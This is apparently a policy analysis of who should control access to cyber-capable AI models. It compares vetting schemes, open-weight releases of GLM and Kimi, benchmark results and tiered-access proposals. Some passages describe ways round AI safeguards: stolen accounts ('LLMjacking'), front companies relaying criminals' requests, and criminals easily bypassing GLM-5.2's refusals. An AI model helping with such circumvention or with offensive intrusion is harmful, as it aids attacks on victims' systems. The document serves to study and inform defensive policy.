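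Free tools still matter collectively, since 17 of the 20 tools Recorded Future detected most often in 2024 were at least partly open source. Security Magazine's *There was a 12% increase in brute force cyberattack techniques in 2024* (2024) reports that offensive tools set off about 54% of the security company Elastic's malware alerts, and that Cobalt Strike alone set off half of those. However, an authorised test can also set off an alert.

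All of these studies count use by attackers but not the break-ins that defenders prevented by testing their systems with Metasploit, so they can't settle whether publishing Metasploit did more good than harm.

### What Fortra's vetting was worth

When customers download a program, screening controls only who gets a copy directly from the seller. One careless or dishonest customer can then put it on a criminal market, and stricter checks on later applicants won't bring it back. MDSec seems to have learned from this. It doesn't let prospective customers run trial copies of its Nighthawk tool on their own machines, because it considers such trials one of the most likely ways for a tool to leak.

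Vetting still created some barrier, at least for a while. The gang that reportedly paid $30,000 to get Cobalt Strike would have paid nothing for Metasploit. Restricting sales also let Fortra go to court over unlicensed copies, whereas Rapid7 can't object to a criminal merely having Metasploit, because the licence allows it. The police can seize a criminal's server in either case.

These are modest benefits for a scheme that excluded some honest people for years. But the comparison is limited, because the two programs do somewhat different jobs and nobody knows how much more damage criminals would have done with Cobalt Strike if they could have downloaded the current version for free from the start.

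### Where a hosted model differs

A customer who uses Claude or GPT-6 Cyber never receives the model, so there is no copy to crack unless someone steals it from the developer. This removes the main way Fortra's vetting failed. The developer can also watch for misuse and close an account at once, as OpenAI showed when it accidentally cut off vetted researchers in August. Fortra could not switch off cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, and it took Fortra and the police years to disrupt them.

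But thieves can steal an account instead. In "LLMjacking", attackers use stolen access to a hosted model at the owner's expense. CrowdStrike (2026) describes one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, and Recorded Future (2026) reports that attackers who break into companies' cloud systems increasingly look for AI services there. If the victim has been approved for offensive work, the thief may get the same reduced restrictions, which is why both developers now impose strict login rules. They can easily notice a sudden flood of requests, but they might mistake a thief who sends a few dozen a day for a busy tester.

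Sharing is harder to prevent, because the person logging in has been approved. A gang that once bought Cobalt Strike licences could set up a small testing company, wait until it qualified, and run other criminals' requests through it. The AI developer might notice that the firm's targets had nothing to do with its clients, but only if it kept the data. Anthropic does not do so for every organisation.

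Revoking a customer's access also doesn't recall what the model has already produced. An exploit is a file, so a thief can copy and sell it, as with cracked versions of Cobalt Strike. If a developer takes a week to spot a bad customer, it may be too late to stop the customer's best exploit from spreading, though revoking access can still keep the customer from making another with the model.

The case for Metasploit doesn't fully apply to AI models either. Most of its exploits are for flaws that are already public, so defenders can usually install a patch, and many attackers have the exploit anyway. A model that finds unknown flaws may give attackers something they did not have, before a patch exists.

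## GLM and Kimi: cyber-capable models that anyone can download

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse a thief an account, but the thief may then download a model that doesn't require one. In 2026 the most capable downloadable cyber models came from two Chinese companies, Z.ai, which makes GLM, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. How much the American companies' vetting achieves depends on how far these models lag behind the restricted ones and on what defenders do in the meantime.

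### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within two weeks, results from two security companies suggested that GLM-5.2 could compete with American models.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested whether models could find one kind of flaw, in which a website shows a private record to anyone who types its number into the address. Like the web server that gives out its password file, the program is missing a check, so a model has no dangerous line of code to look for. Semgrep scored each model with a measure called F1, which combines precision (P), the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall (R), the share of real flaws that the model finds:

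F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A low value for either one lowers the score. GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37% or 28%, depending on the Claude model it used. Semgrep's own product, which identifies where to look and then directs a model there, scored 53% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT-5.5.

Semgrep ran the test once and warned readers not to conclude too much from it. The company's new results in August justified the warning. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reported a score of only 26.8% for GLM-5.2, compared with 65.6% for Claude Opus 5. Of the flaws GLM-5.2 reported, 83% were real, but it found only 16% of those that existed, while Opus 5 found 59%. Missing flaws is a bigger problem for a defender, who wants to find them all, than for an attacker, who may need only one.

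The other company, Graphistry, tested how well models investigate security problems. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, the best result for an open-weight model, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Graphistry's own software solved 35 when it used Claude Opus. Neither company's result shows how well GLM-5.2 writes exploits, the work that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict most tightly.

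CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code and scores how far the model gets towards a full exploit for each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the model handled short technical tasks about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 but could not finish any of the attack scenarios with many dependent steps.

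### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights by the end of the month. Before then, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than CAISI had measured earlier that month. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

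K3 fell furthest behind at the last and most harmful stage, where an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models reached this stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 reached it for none.

The institutes also tested K3 on the simulated company network they had used for Mythos Preview. It completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once somebody had given it a way in. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

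The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the scores overstate what an ordinary customer can get from those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In another set of tests, the public version of Claude Fable 5 refused every offensive challenge. A person without verified access, whether a thief or an honest tester, may therefore get more offensive work out of K3, even though it is the weaker model.

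### How long the lag is

Britain's AISI estimates how far an open-weight model lags by finding a closed model that performs about equally well and counting the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI published a newer comparison on 8 December. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

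- On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.
- On a version where the attacker starts outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, but its average performance was similar.
- On a well-secured network with no known way in, both models failed all 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

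| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | ExploitBench | None identified, but weaker than GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | More than 3 months |
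| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4.5 months |

A lag of about five months, give or take two, fits most of these results. The lag could be longer for exploit writing, because K3 did badly at it in July and AISI did not test that skill in December. Ten or twelve attempts per network are too few to reveal a modest difference between two models.

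Also, nobody can measure the lag behind a closed model until an open one catches up with it. K3.1 Pro has not caught up with Astra, which came out in September. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027.

Anthropic predicted in April that other developers would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the prediction was about right. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, seven months after the first Glasswing partners got access.

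### Z.ai delays, Moonshot filters

Z.ai specifically trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that during that time only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, and only in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities and ranked behind only those two at writing exploits.

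Z.ai chose who could use the model during those two weeks, but its main decision was when to release it to everyone. It never had to decide whether a bounty hunter counts as a professional, or explain a refusal. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models.

A two-week delay gives maintainers very little time to repair flaws. Google's Project Zero normally gives a maintainer 90 days to repair a single flaw, and Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400. Stronger safeguards would not help much either, because anyone with the weights can remove them. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. Its offer to scan open-source projects was probably more useful than the delay, but only to maintainers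 who had time to make the repairs.

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing cyber-related data from its training while keeping its general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. The filtered model still did better than K3 and then matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Much of its hacking ability seems to come from being good at programming, which Moonshot wants to keep.

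Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This would still allow it to publish a model as capable as Astra, because closed models set the frontier and matching them doesn't extend it. Astra's abilities are dangerous partly because so few people can use them without restrictions, and publishing an equal model would change that.

### The argument that restrictions miss the system

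Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that limiting access to one model is "necessary but not sufficient". A model works inside other software that gives it tools, directs its search and checks its answers. They argue that offensive capability belongs to this whole system, so a government that restricts only the model may be restricting the wrong thing.

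Their own evidence comes from a very small open-weight model on an ordinary laptop. They planted nine flaws in a short program, and the model found all nine with the help of software they had built around the model. Without the hand-built parts, it pointed to the code behind two of the flaws and could not trigger any. The result therefore depended mostly on conventional security software and the people who had set it up.

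Riegler and colleagues had refined their system on those same nine flaws, and they accept that the result doesn't generalise to other programs. They cite stronger evidence from another project, AgentFlow, in which an open-weight model found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search ran for a week on 192 processors, far more computing power than an ordinary thief could get but within a government's means.

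They also cite AISI's scores on expert-level hacking tasks, 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The three-point difference means little, since AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview. The scores show that Anthropic's restrictions covered an ability that a second company already had. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI similarly concluded that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. Both models are closed, so the scores don't show how far behind the open ones are.

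Riegler and colleagues are right that access to a model is only part of what an attacker needs. But they didn't test a larger model, so they can't say how much a better one would have helped. Semgrep's results suggest it can help a great deal. In August, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6% with only a prompt, more than Semgrep's specialised product scored in June with an older model. Keeping the best model from attackers therefore still limits what they can do, even if they have excellent software for running other models.

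### What the delay is worth

The usual argument for restrictions is that they give defenders time. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have the same capabilities without the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions give defenders time to deal with particular exploits in particular products, but think that time is less useful when the policy is meant to contain hacking ability in general.

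The value of a delay depends on how many flaws defenders repair during it. Mozilla used its early access to fix flaws in Firefox, so an attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro can't use those flaws against anyone who has updated the browser. Open-source maintainers benefited much less from the same months, and Anthropic's public ledger still listed few repairs when Moonshot released the weights. A longer delay would have helped these maintainers somewhat, but money and engineers to make the repairs would have helped them more.

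The delay recurs whenever a closed model improves. Vetted defenders can then search for flaws that no downloadable model can find yet, and they keep that lead as long as the open models stay behind.

Attackers also need skill to use what they download. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware seen in real attacks still weren't very good. He said the skill needed to attack on a much larger scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

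That was in June, and each new model does more of the work itself. By December, K3.1 Pro could break into a test network protected by antivirus software for about $42 per successful run. Riegler and colleagues add that a lack of skill has never held back the state-backed groups and organised criminals whom governments worry about most. This is a good reason not to rely on vetting to stop a foreign intelligence service, but a weaker objection to using it against ordinary thieves, who may have no other way to get expert help.

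A thief who can't run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 at home can rent computers or pay a company that already hosts the model. Few people have the hardware to run either at home, because GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A hosting company could monitor its customers, as OpenAI does, but the thief can look for one that doesn't.

The best closed models also remain ahead. Only Astra could break into the one of AISI's three networks that had no known weaknesses. Restricting Astra therefore mainly protects organisations that already maintain their systems well. A clinic with unpatched servers gains much less, because a model that anyone can download may be enough to break in.

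### Who gains from open weights

The strongest argument for publishing weights is that it gives access to people whom the American schemes leave out. Lone bounty hunters, whom both companies bar from their higher tiers, can use GLM-5.3 without asking anyone, and so can testers in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak. In Semgrep's August test, GLM-5.3 also cost less for each real flaw found, at $0.15 compared with $0.44 for Claude Opus 5, though it found far fewer flaws. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

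An organisation that can run the model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, can also keep its data private. But a poor researcher usually has to rent the model, which means sending the data to whoever hosts it.

Open weights also make defenders less dependent on decisions made elsewhere. AISI notes that a developer can't change or withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. A British hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines would keep it even if the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Woodward and Rogoyski call open-weight models a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also a more "politically exposed" one.

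The same permanence is the case against publication, because a developer that discovers its model is helping criminals can't recall the copies. The safeguards are often weak to begin with. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI also found no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks. K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's December tests, so the testers didn't need to remove its safeguards.

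As with Metasploit, the harm from publishing a model depends on what attackers could already do. GLM-5.2 gave competent criminal groups a cheaper assistant, and it gave excluded defenders something close to what approved customers had used in February. Publishing an open-weight model that could do what Astra does would be much harder to justify, because it would expose even well-run organisations to attack before most of them had time to use Astra on their own systems.

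### Could a government restrict them?

Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be looking at ways to regulate open models as their abilities approached those of closed ones, but it gave no details of any rule. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills. OpenAI would lose customers to such models, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

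The United States could forbid its own developers to publish the weights of very capable models, but this would not affect GLM or Kimi. It could also forbid American companies to use or host Chinese models, but honest companies would then lose their fallback when Claude or GPT refused to help, while criminals would keep their copies. Current export law probably offers little help, since it does not control information that is already public.

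Mandatory testing before publication is a more promising rule, because a regulator can do little once a model is public. Riegler and colleagues also want developers to find out what other people could get from an open-weight model before releasing it. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 a few days before its planned release, so such tests are practical, but the institutes had no power to delay the release.

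China does have that power over Z.ai and Moonshot. In October it published draft export controls, then still open for comment, that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. It isn't clear whether publishing a general model's weights would count as an export. If it would, Beijing could do more to slow the spread of these capabilities than any US rule could, and Chinese officials would decide which models a bug bounty hunter in Nigeria or a hospital in Britain could download.

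## How the deciders compare, and how their roles could be divided

A developer can close a thief's account within minutes but can't stop the thief from opening one with a competitor. Governments can set binding rules for every developer in their country, though they see little of what the developers' customers do. The table compares developers and governments with professional bodies, licensing laws such as Singapore's, and the open release of a model's weights.

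| | Developer | Government | Profession | Licensing law | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | Requests and outputs, unless a customer has a data exemption | Criminal records and intelligence | Exam results and sample reports, plus the agreed scope under CHECK | Directors' records and, on demand, records of jobs | Nothing after the download |
| Speed | Minutes to weeks | Hours to impose the June ban, 18 days to lift it | A day or two for an exam, a year for CREST's leak inquiry | Up to about eight weeks for a licence | Immediate |
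| Defenders wrongly excluded | Lone researchers in the higher tiers, people in unsupported regions | Foreigners, including allies, and firms left off official lists | Self-taught testers and freelancers | Small firms that can't afford the paperwork | None by rule, but many lack the hardware |
| Attackers wrongly admitted | Those with a clean ID or a stolen account | Citizens with bad intentions, under a nationality test | Skilled people who hide their aims | Dishonest employees of licensed firms | Anyone who can run the model |
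| Conflicts of interest | Sells the models and competing security tools | Hacks for its own purposes, has political disputes with developers | Members judge rivals, exams bring in fees | The minister who hears appeals also directs the licensing officer | The publisher gains users |
| Appeal | None outside the company | Courts, slowly | Mostly within the body | To the minister | Not needed |
| Reach across borders | Wide, but subject to US orders | Domestic developers and their foreign users | International for OSCP and CREST, British for CHECK | One country | Worldwide |
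| Power to monitor and revoke | Strong and immediate | Can order a developer to cut people off | Can withdraw a credential but can't see how people use models | Can inspect, fine and revoke | None |

The system owner's permission hardly appears in the table, and even CHECK reports it only after the test. None of these arrangements has a retailer, for example, tell a model's developer that a tester may attack the retailer's web server.

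A developer's wide reach can also leave whole regions without a say. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that Project Glasswing had no African members and that no African government could change this. Outsiders can't confirm the lack of African members, because Anthropic didn't name most of the organisations it admitted. The claim about governments has become less true since October, because an African bank can now apply if Anthropic offers its services in that country, though the bank's access still depends on one American company's opinion of the country's laws.

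### What selective access did in 2026

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best measurement so far of what happens when a developer picks the defenders. It uses public vulnerability records to compare Glasswing's launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms bar. Relative to the barred firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

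The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by more than half only because the firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws while the number exploited did not change. This suggests that attackers did not take advantage of the extra disclosures, but it can't show whether users installed the patches.

Mosk also followed outside researchers who earn bounties for finding flaws in companies' software and who had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the admitted firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Exclusion therefore shifted their work to software the model had not reached. This is a smaller loss to security than critics of Glasswing might have expected, although the researchers may have earned less.

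### An invented screening example

A gatekeeper can mistakenly admit an attacker or reject a defender. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply to use a model for offensive work, and 1% of them are malicious. The gatekeeper rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
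| Admitted | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Suppose 100 attackers and 9,900 defenders apply for access, and the gatekeeper judges 90% of each group correctly. The gatekeeper admits 10 attackers and rejects 90 attackers and 990 defenders. Eleven of every twelve rejections are mistakes because defenders far outnumber attackers. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that an applicant is dangerous.

Whether this gate does more good than harm depends on how much damage one attacker could do with the model, and on how good a model the rejected applicants can download instead. Let H be the harm one attacker would do with the restricted model, and B the harm one defender would prevent with it. Let q be the quality of the open substitute, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it is just as good. Rejecting an attacker prevents only the harm that the substitute can't do, which is (1 − q)H. Rejecting a defender likewise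 loses (1 − q)B. If running the scheme costs C, its net value is:

V = (1 − q)(90H − 990B) − C

Before counting the cost, the gate helps only if one attacker does more than 11 times the harm that one defender prevents. Now set B at 1, and suppose that paperwork and delay cost each applicant a twentieth of that, so C is 500. The gate's value is then:

| Harm one attacker can do (H) | No substitute (q = 0) | Substitute half as good (q = 0.5) | Substitute 90% as good (q = 0.9) |
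|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1,040 | −770 | −554 |
| 20 | 310 | −95 | −419 |
| 100 | 7,510 | 3,505 | 301 |

When an attacker can do only 5 units of harm, the gate is a mistake regardless of what people can download. At 20 units, it is worthwhile until the downloadable substitute becomes about 40% as good. At 100 units, it remains worthwhile even when the substitute is very good, but loses most of its value. This supports strict screening for a model that can break into well-secured networks, and little or none for one that decodes captured malware.

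The formula favors the gatekeeper by counting the substitute as equally useful to attackers and defenders. A hospital's lawyers may forbid Chinese models, but a criminal can still use them. If attackers get 90% of the restricted model's value from a downloaded model and rejected defenders get none, the gate does net harm even when H is 100 (900 − 990 − 500 = −590).

Nobody knows the real values. *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues in effect that q is already high. It cites a test in which all eight open-weight models detected a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had made famous. But the testers ran the models on the relevant code, and it is much harder to search a whole operating system for the flaw or write a full exploit. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits in its government test. An open-weight model may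 therefore be a nearly perfect substitute for one task and a poor one for another. The quality of the substitute also changes over time, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly five months.

The harm an attacker can do also depends on the victim. Britain's NCSC observed in March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. That protects a bank with staff watching its network, but not a clinic without such staff.

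### Tiers for a small hospital and an unpaid maintainer

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 guide for AI developers, proposes giving different defenders different levels of access. The developer first rates the model's hacking ability. If that ability is modest, the guide recommends promoting access, perhaps by publishing the weights. For a more dangerous model, the developer should manage access through tiers. If the model could give a small criminal group the abilities of a nation-state, the developer should deny access by default to all but a few defenders.

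The developer then rates each defender on criticality and maturity. Criticality means how much other people depend on the defender. Maturity covers the defender's own security and its capacity to use AI tools. In the guide's sample tiers, major operating system developers and security vendors get nearly unrestricted access. Smaller vendors and independent researchers can write a proof-of-concept exploit but can't get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the standard safeguards.

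The guide gives high priority to critical organisations that lack expertise, such as a small hospital with one IT worker. However, it also strongly recommends giving advanced access only to defenders with moderately good security, a way of overseeing their use of AI, and a record of resolving incidents. The hospital would probably not meet this minimum standard, so it would not get the model despite its high priority.

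The guide proposes giving the model to companies that already protect such organisations. That is sensible for this hospital, whose IT worker has little time to direct an exploit-writing model and mostly needs help finding and patching the weak servers. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* similarly asks governments to provide hospitals, water utilities and local authorities with defensive AI, authorised testing and practical support through trusted security providers. Those providers still have to be paid, and OpenAI wants governments to fund essential services that can't afford the work. That funding would probably help this hospital more than a place in a higher tier.

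The unpaid maintainer of a widely used web server fits the guide less well. Several of its measures of importance, such as revenue share, suit companies, though one is the number of other systems that depend on the defender's work. Its measures of maturity include audits, certificates and governance policies, and a volunteer is unlikely to have any of these. The maintainer would probably count as an independent researcher, whose tier allows the proof of concept needed to test a patch.

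According to the guide, independent researchers would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became much more capable, because they are numerous and hard to oversee. The maintainer could then lose help just as attackers were getting better at finding flaws in the server.

A narrower permission would be better. The maintainer could prove control of the server's official code repository and get help with exploits only for that code. The developer would have to confirm that the repository was the official one, since a thief can easily copy open-source code into a new one. Maintainers can also be dishonest. In 2024 a contributor who had spent about two years gaining the trust of a small project, XZ Utils, put a backdoor into it. But someone who can already change the server's code can do great damage without a model's help, so the extra risk from this permission is fairly small.

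### Other proposals for tiers and shared rules

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts the models themselves into three tiers. Anyone may use a learning model anonymously. An exploration model is for research and development, with registration and other checks that increase with its capability. A frontier model goes only to vetted organisations, which must accept full logging, and its developer may not publish the weights.

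A model gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of its use in a particular field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). Its tier is the highest of the four scores:

T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}

A modest model sold to schools could therefore end up in the frontier tier if it can act for long periods without supervision. Toh and Jain also let X stand for the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloading, and require that:

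X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The limit B falls or stays the same as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and better evidence of safety can raise it. Toh and Jain don't specify how quickly the limit should fall, so the formula can't be used to decide whether a particular tester should get GPT-6 Cyber.

Toh and Jain are more specific about who should assign the tiers. Developers can assign them quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and use coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, who would use criteria set by an international body like the one that publishes technical standards for the internet. They accept that some developers will publish powerful models regardless.

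In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are excluded. She wants a shared public framework to replace each company's own rules. She contrasts the classified threshold in President Trump's June order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand access to a model. RUSI has already worked on shared rules for the outside experts who test models for safety. Its *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) draws on 39 experts to match kinds of access with their risks. With a similar list for penetration testers, the two-person firm would know what it had to prove for each kind of work.

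Other proposals try to avoid handing out attack tools at all. Zhuo and colleagues would confine offensive agents to audited practice networks and use the findings to train agents that can only defend. Maintainers could benefit without anyone vetting them, but this approach would not help a tester who must show a bank that its real network is vulnerable.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) mentions an international committee modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but considers the political climate more favourable to an arms race. Models would also be harder to inspect than nuclear plants. Inspectors can account for a plant's uranium, but someone can copy a model's weights without leaving anything for an inspector to count.

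### Who would do what

The checks do not all have to be done by one organisation. Suppose a retailer hires the two-person firm to attack its web server with a restricted model. The work could be divided like this:

1. A professional body attests the firm's skill. CREST already assesses how firms supervise AI tools, and the first ten it accredited come from seven countries, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*. For people without certificates, the body could examine flaws they have reported and maintainers have accepted.
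2. The retailer attests authorisation. It signs a permission that lists the systems, dates and methods, and places a code on the server to prove control of it.
3. The developer checks the firm's identity and both attestations, unlocks the model for that job, and monitors conduct. With the retailer's permission on file, software could compare each target with the list.
4. An independent public body sets the criteria for every participating developer and hears appeals. It can order a developer to reconsider a refusal or restore an account.

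The government could still pass on intelligence about suspect firms and pay for small hospitals' access, without approving every customer.

The scheme has a large gap, because the owner's permission matters only for systems someone else owns. Anyone may download an open-source web server and attack their own copy. An exploit that works on the copy will often work on the retailer's server too, so a thief can develop it lawfully and then use it against the retailer. For such research, the developer would have to rely on the applicant's record and conduct, or on a narrow permission like the maintainer's.

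Choosing the independent body would also be difficult. Anthropic has suggested an independent body for large security projects, but not for appeals against its own decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could help draft criteria, but its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it should not hear complaints about them. A new body could begin with developers that agreed by contract to follow its rulings, but binding the others would require a law.

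Developers might refuse to join if readmitting someone made them liable for what that person did next. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that governments should protect from liability developers that give vetted researchers agreed capabilities under suitable safeguards. That protection should lapse if a developer ignores signs of misuse.

### Cost, delay, capture and blacklists

Checks cost money, which burdens small applicants most. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an individual applying to OpenAI already needs a government ID check and a hardware key. The divided scheme would add a signed permission for each job on someone else's system, but applicants could use one attestation of skill with several developers. The developers could fund the independent body through a levy on their sales, at rates they don't control.

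Appeals need not take much staff time. If half of the 1,080 people rejected in the invented example appealed, and each case took three hours, the work would take 1,620 hours, or roughly one reviewer's working year. The bigger problem is that attackers can appeal too. Suppose the reviewer admits 80% of the honest people who appeal and 20% of the malicious ones. That would admit 396 more defenders and nine more attackers, nearly doubling the number of attackers with access. This is worthwhile only if one attacker does less than 44 times the harm that one defender prevents. Appeals for access to the most dangerous models would therefore need stricter evidence than appeals for the lower tiers.

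Delay is a more serious problem, since a body that took two years to agree on its criteria would produce rules for obsolete models. RUSI suggests starting with basic disclosure and published criteria, and adding formal standards later. Developers would still suspend accounts immediately, but the independent body could set a short deadline for justifying each suspension. Such a deadline would have helped the researchers OpenAI cut off by mistake in August.

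The R Street Institute objects that any system of tiers favours incumbents. Large companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose many of the same early partners. *Asymmetry by Design* accepts that favouring particular defenders may harm competition, and leaves the problem for further study. An independent body wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because the same companies would try to influence its criteria. The body could reduce incumbents' advantage by giving maintainers and small firms seats on its board, barring companies from ruling on their competitors' cases, and accepting evidence of past work in place of expensive certificates.

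The R Street Institute would prefer to open access to everyone. It argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code first. This is true of code the bank wrote, but the bank also runs software from dozens of suppliers and has to wait for their patches, while the attacker may need only one flaw.

Hurel also worries about capture by governments. A developer that negotiates alone with Washington is easier to pressure than several developers that follow a common public standard. Such a standard would make political favouritism easier to spot, though it would not have stopped Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from sending his letter in June.

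The hardest choice is whether companies should share blacklists. Without a shared blacklist, an attacker rejected by Anthropic can try OpenAI. Suppose both companies screen as accurately as the invented gatekeeper, their mistakes are unrelated, and everyone rejected by one applies to the other. Then 19 of the 100 attackers get into at least one scheme, compared with 10 under a single gatekeeper, but only 99 honest applicants are rejected by both, compared with 990. If each company automatically accepted the other's refusals, they would keep out nine more attackers, but also 891 more honest applicants.

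In practice the companies' mistakes would overlap, because they look at similar evidence, so a second application would help fewer honest people than this, but the option would still be worth preserving. Developers should share reports of confirmed misuse, such as an attack on a stranger's server, but not failed ID checks or ordinary refusals. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a way to exchange information about threats. Anyone put on a shared list should normally be told, be able to challenge the evidence before the independent body, and come off the list after a fixed period unless there is new evidence against them. The police might sometimes need to delay that notice during an investigation, but the independent body should set the maximum delay.
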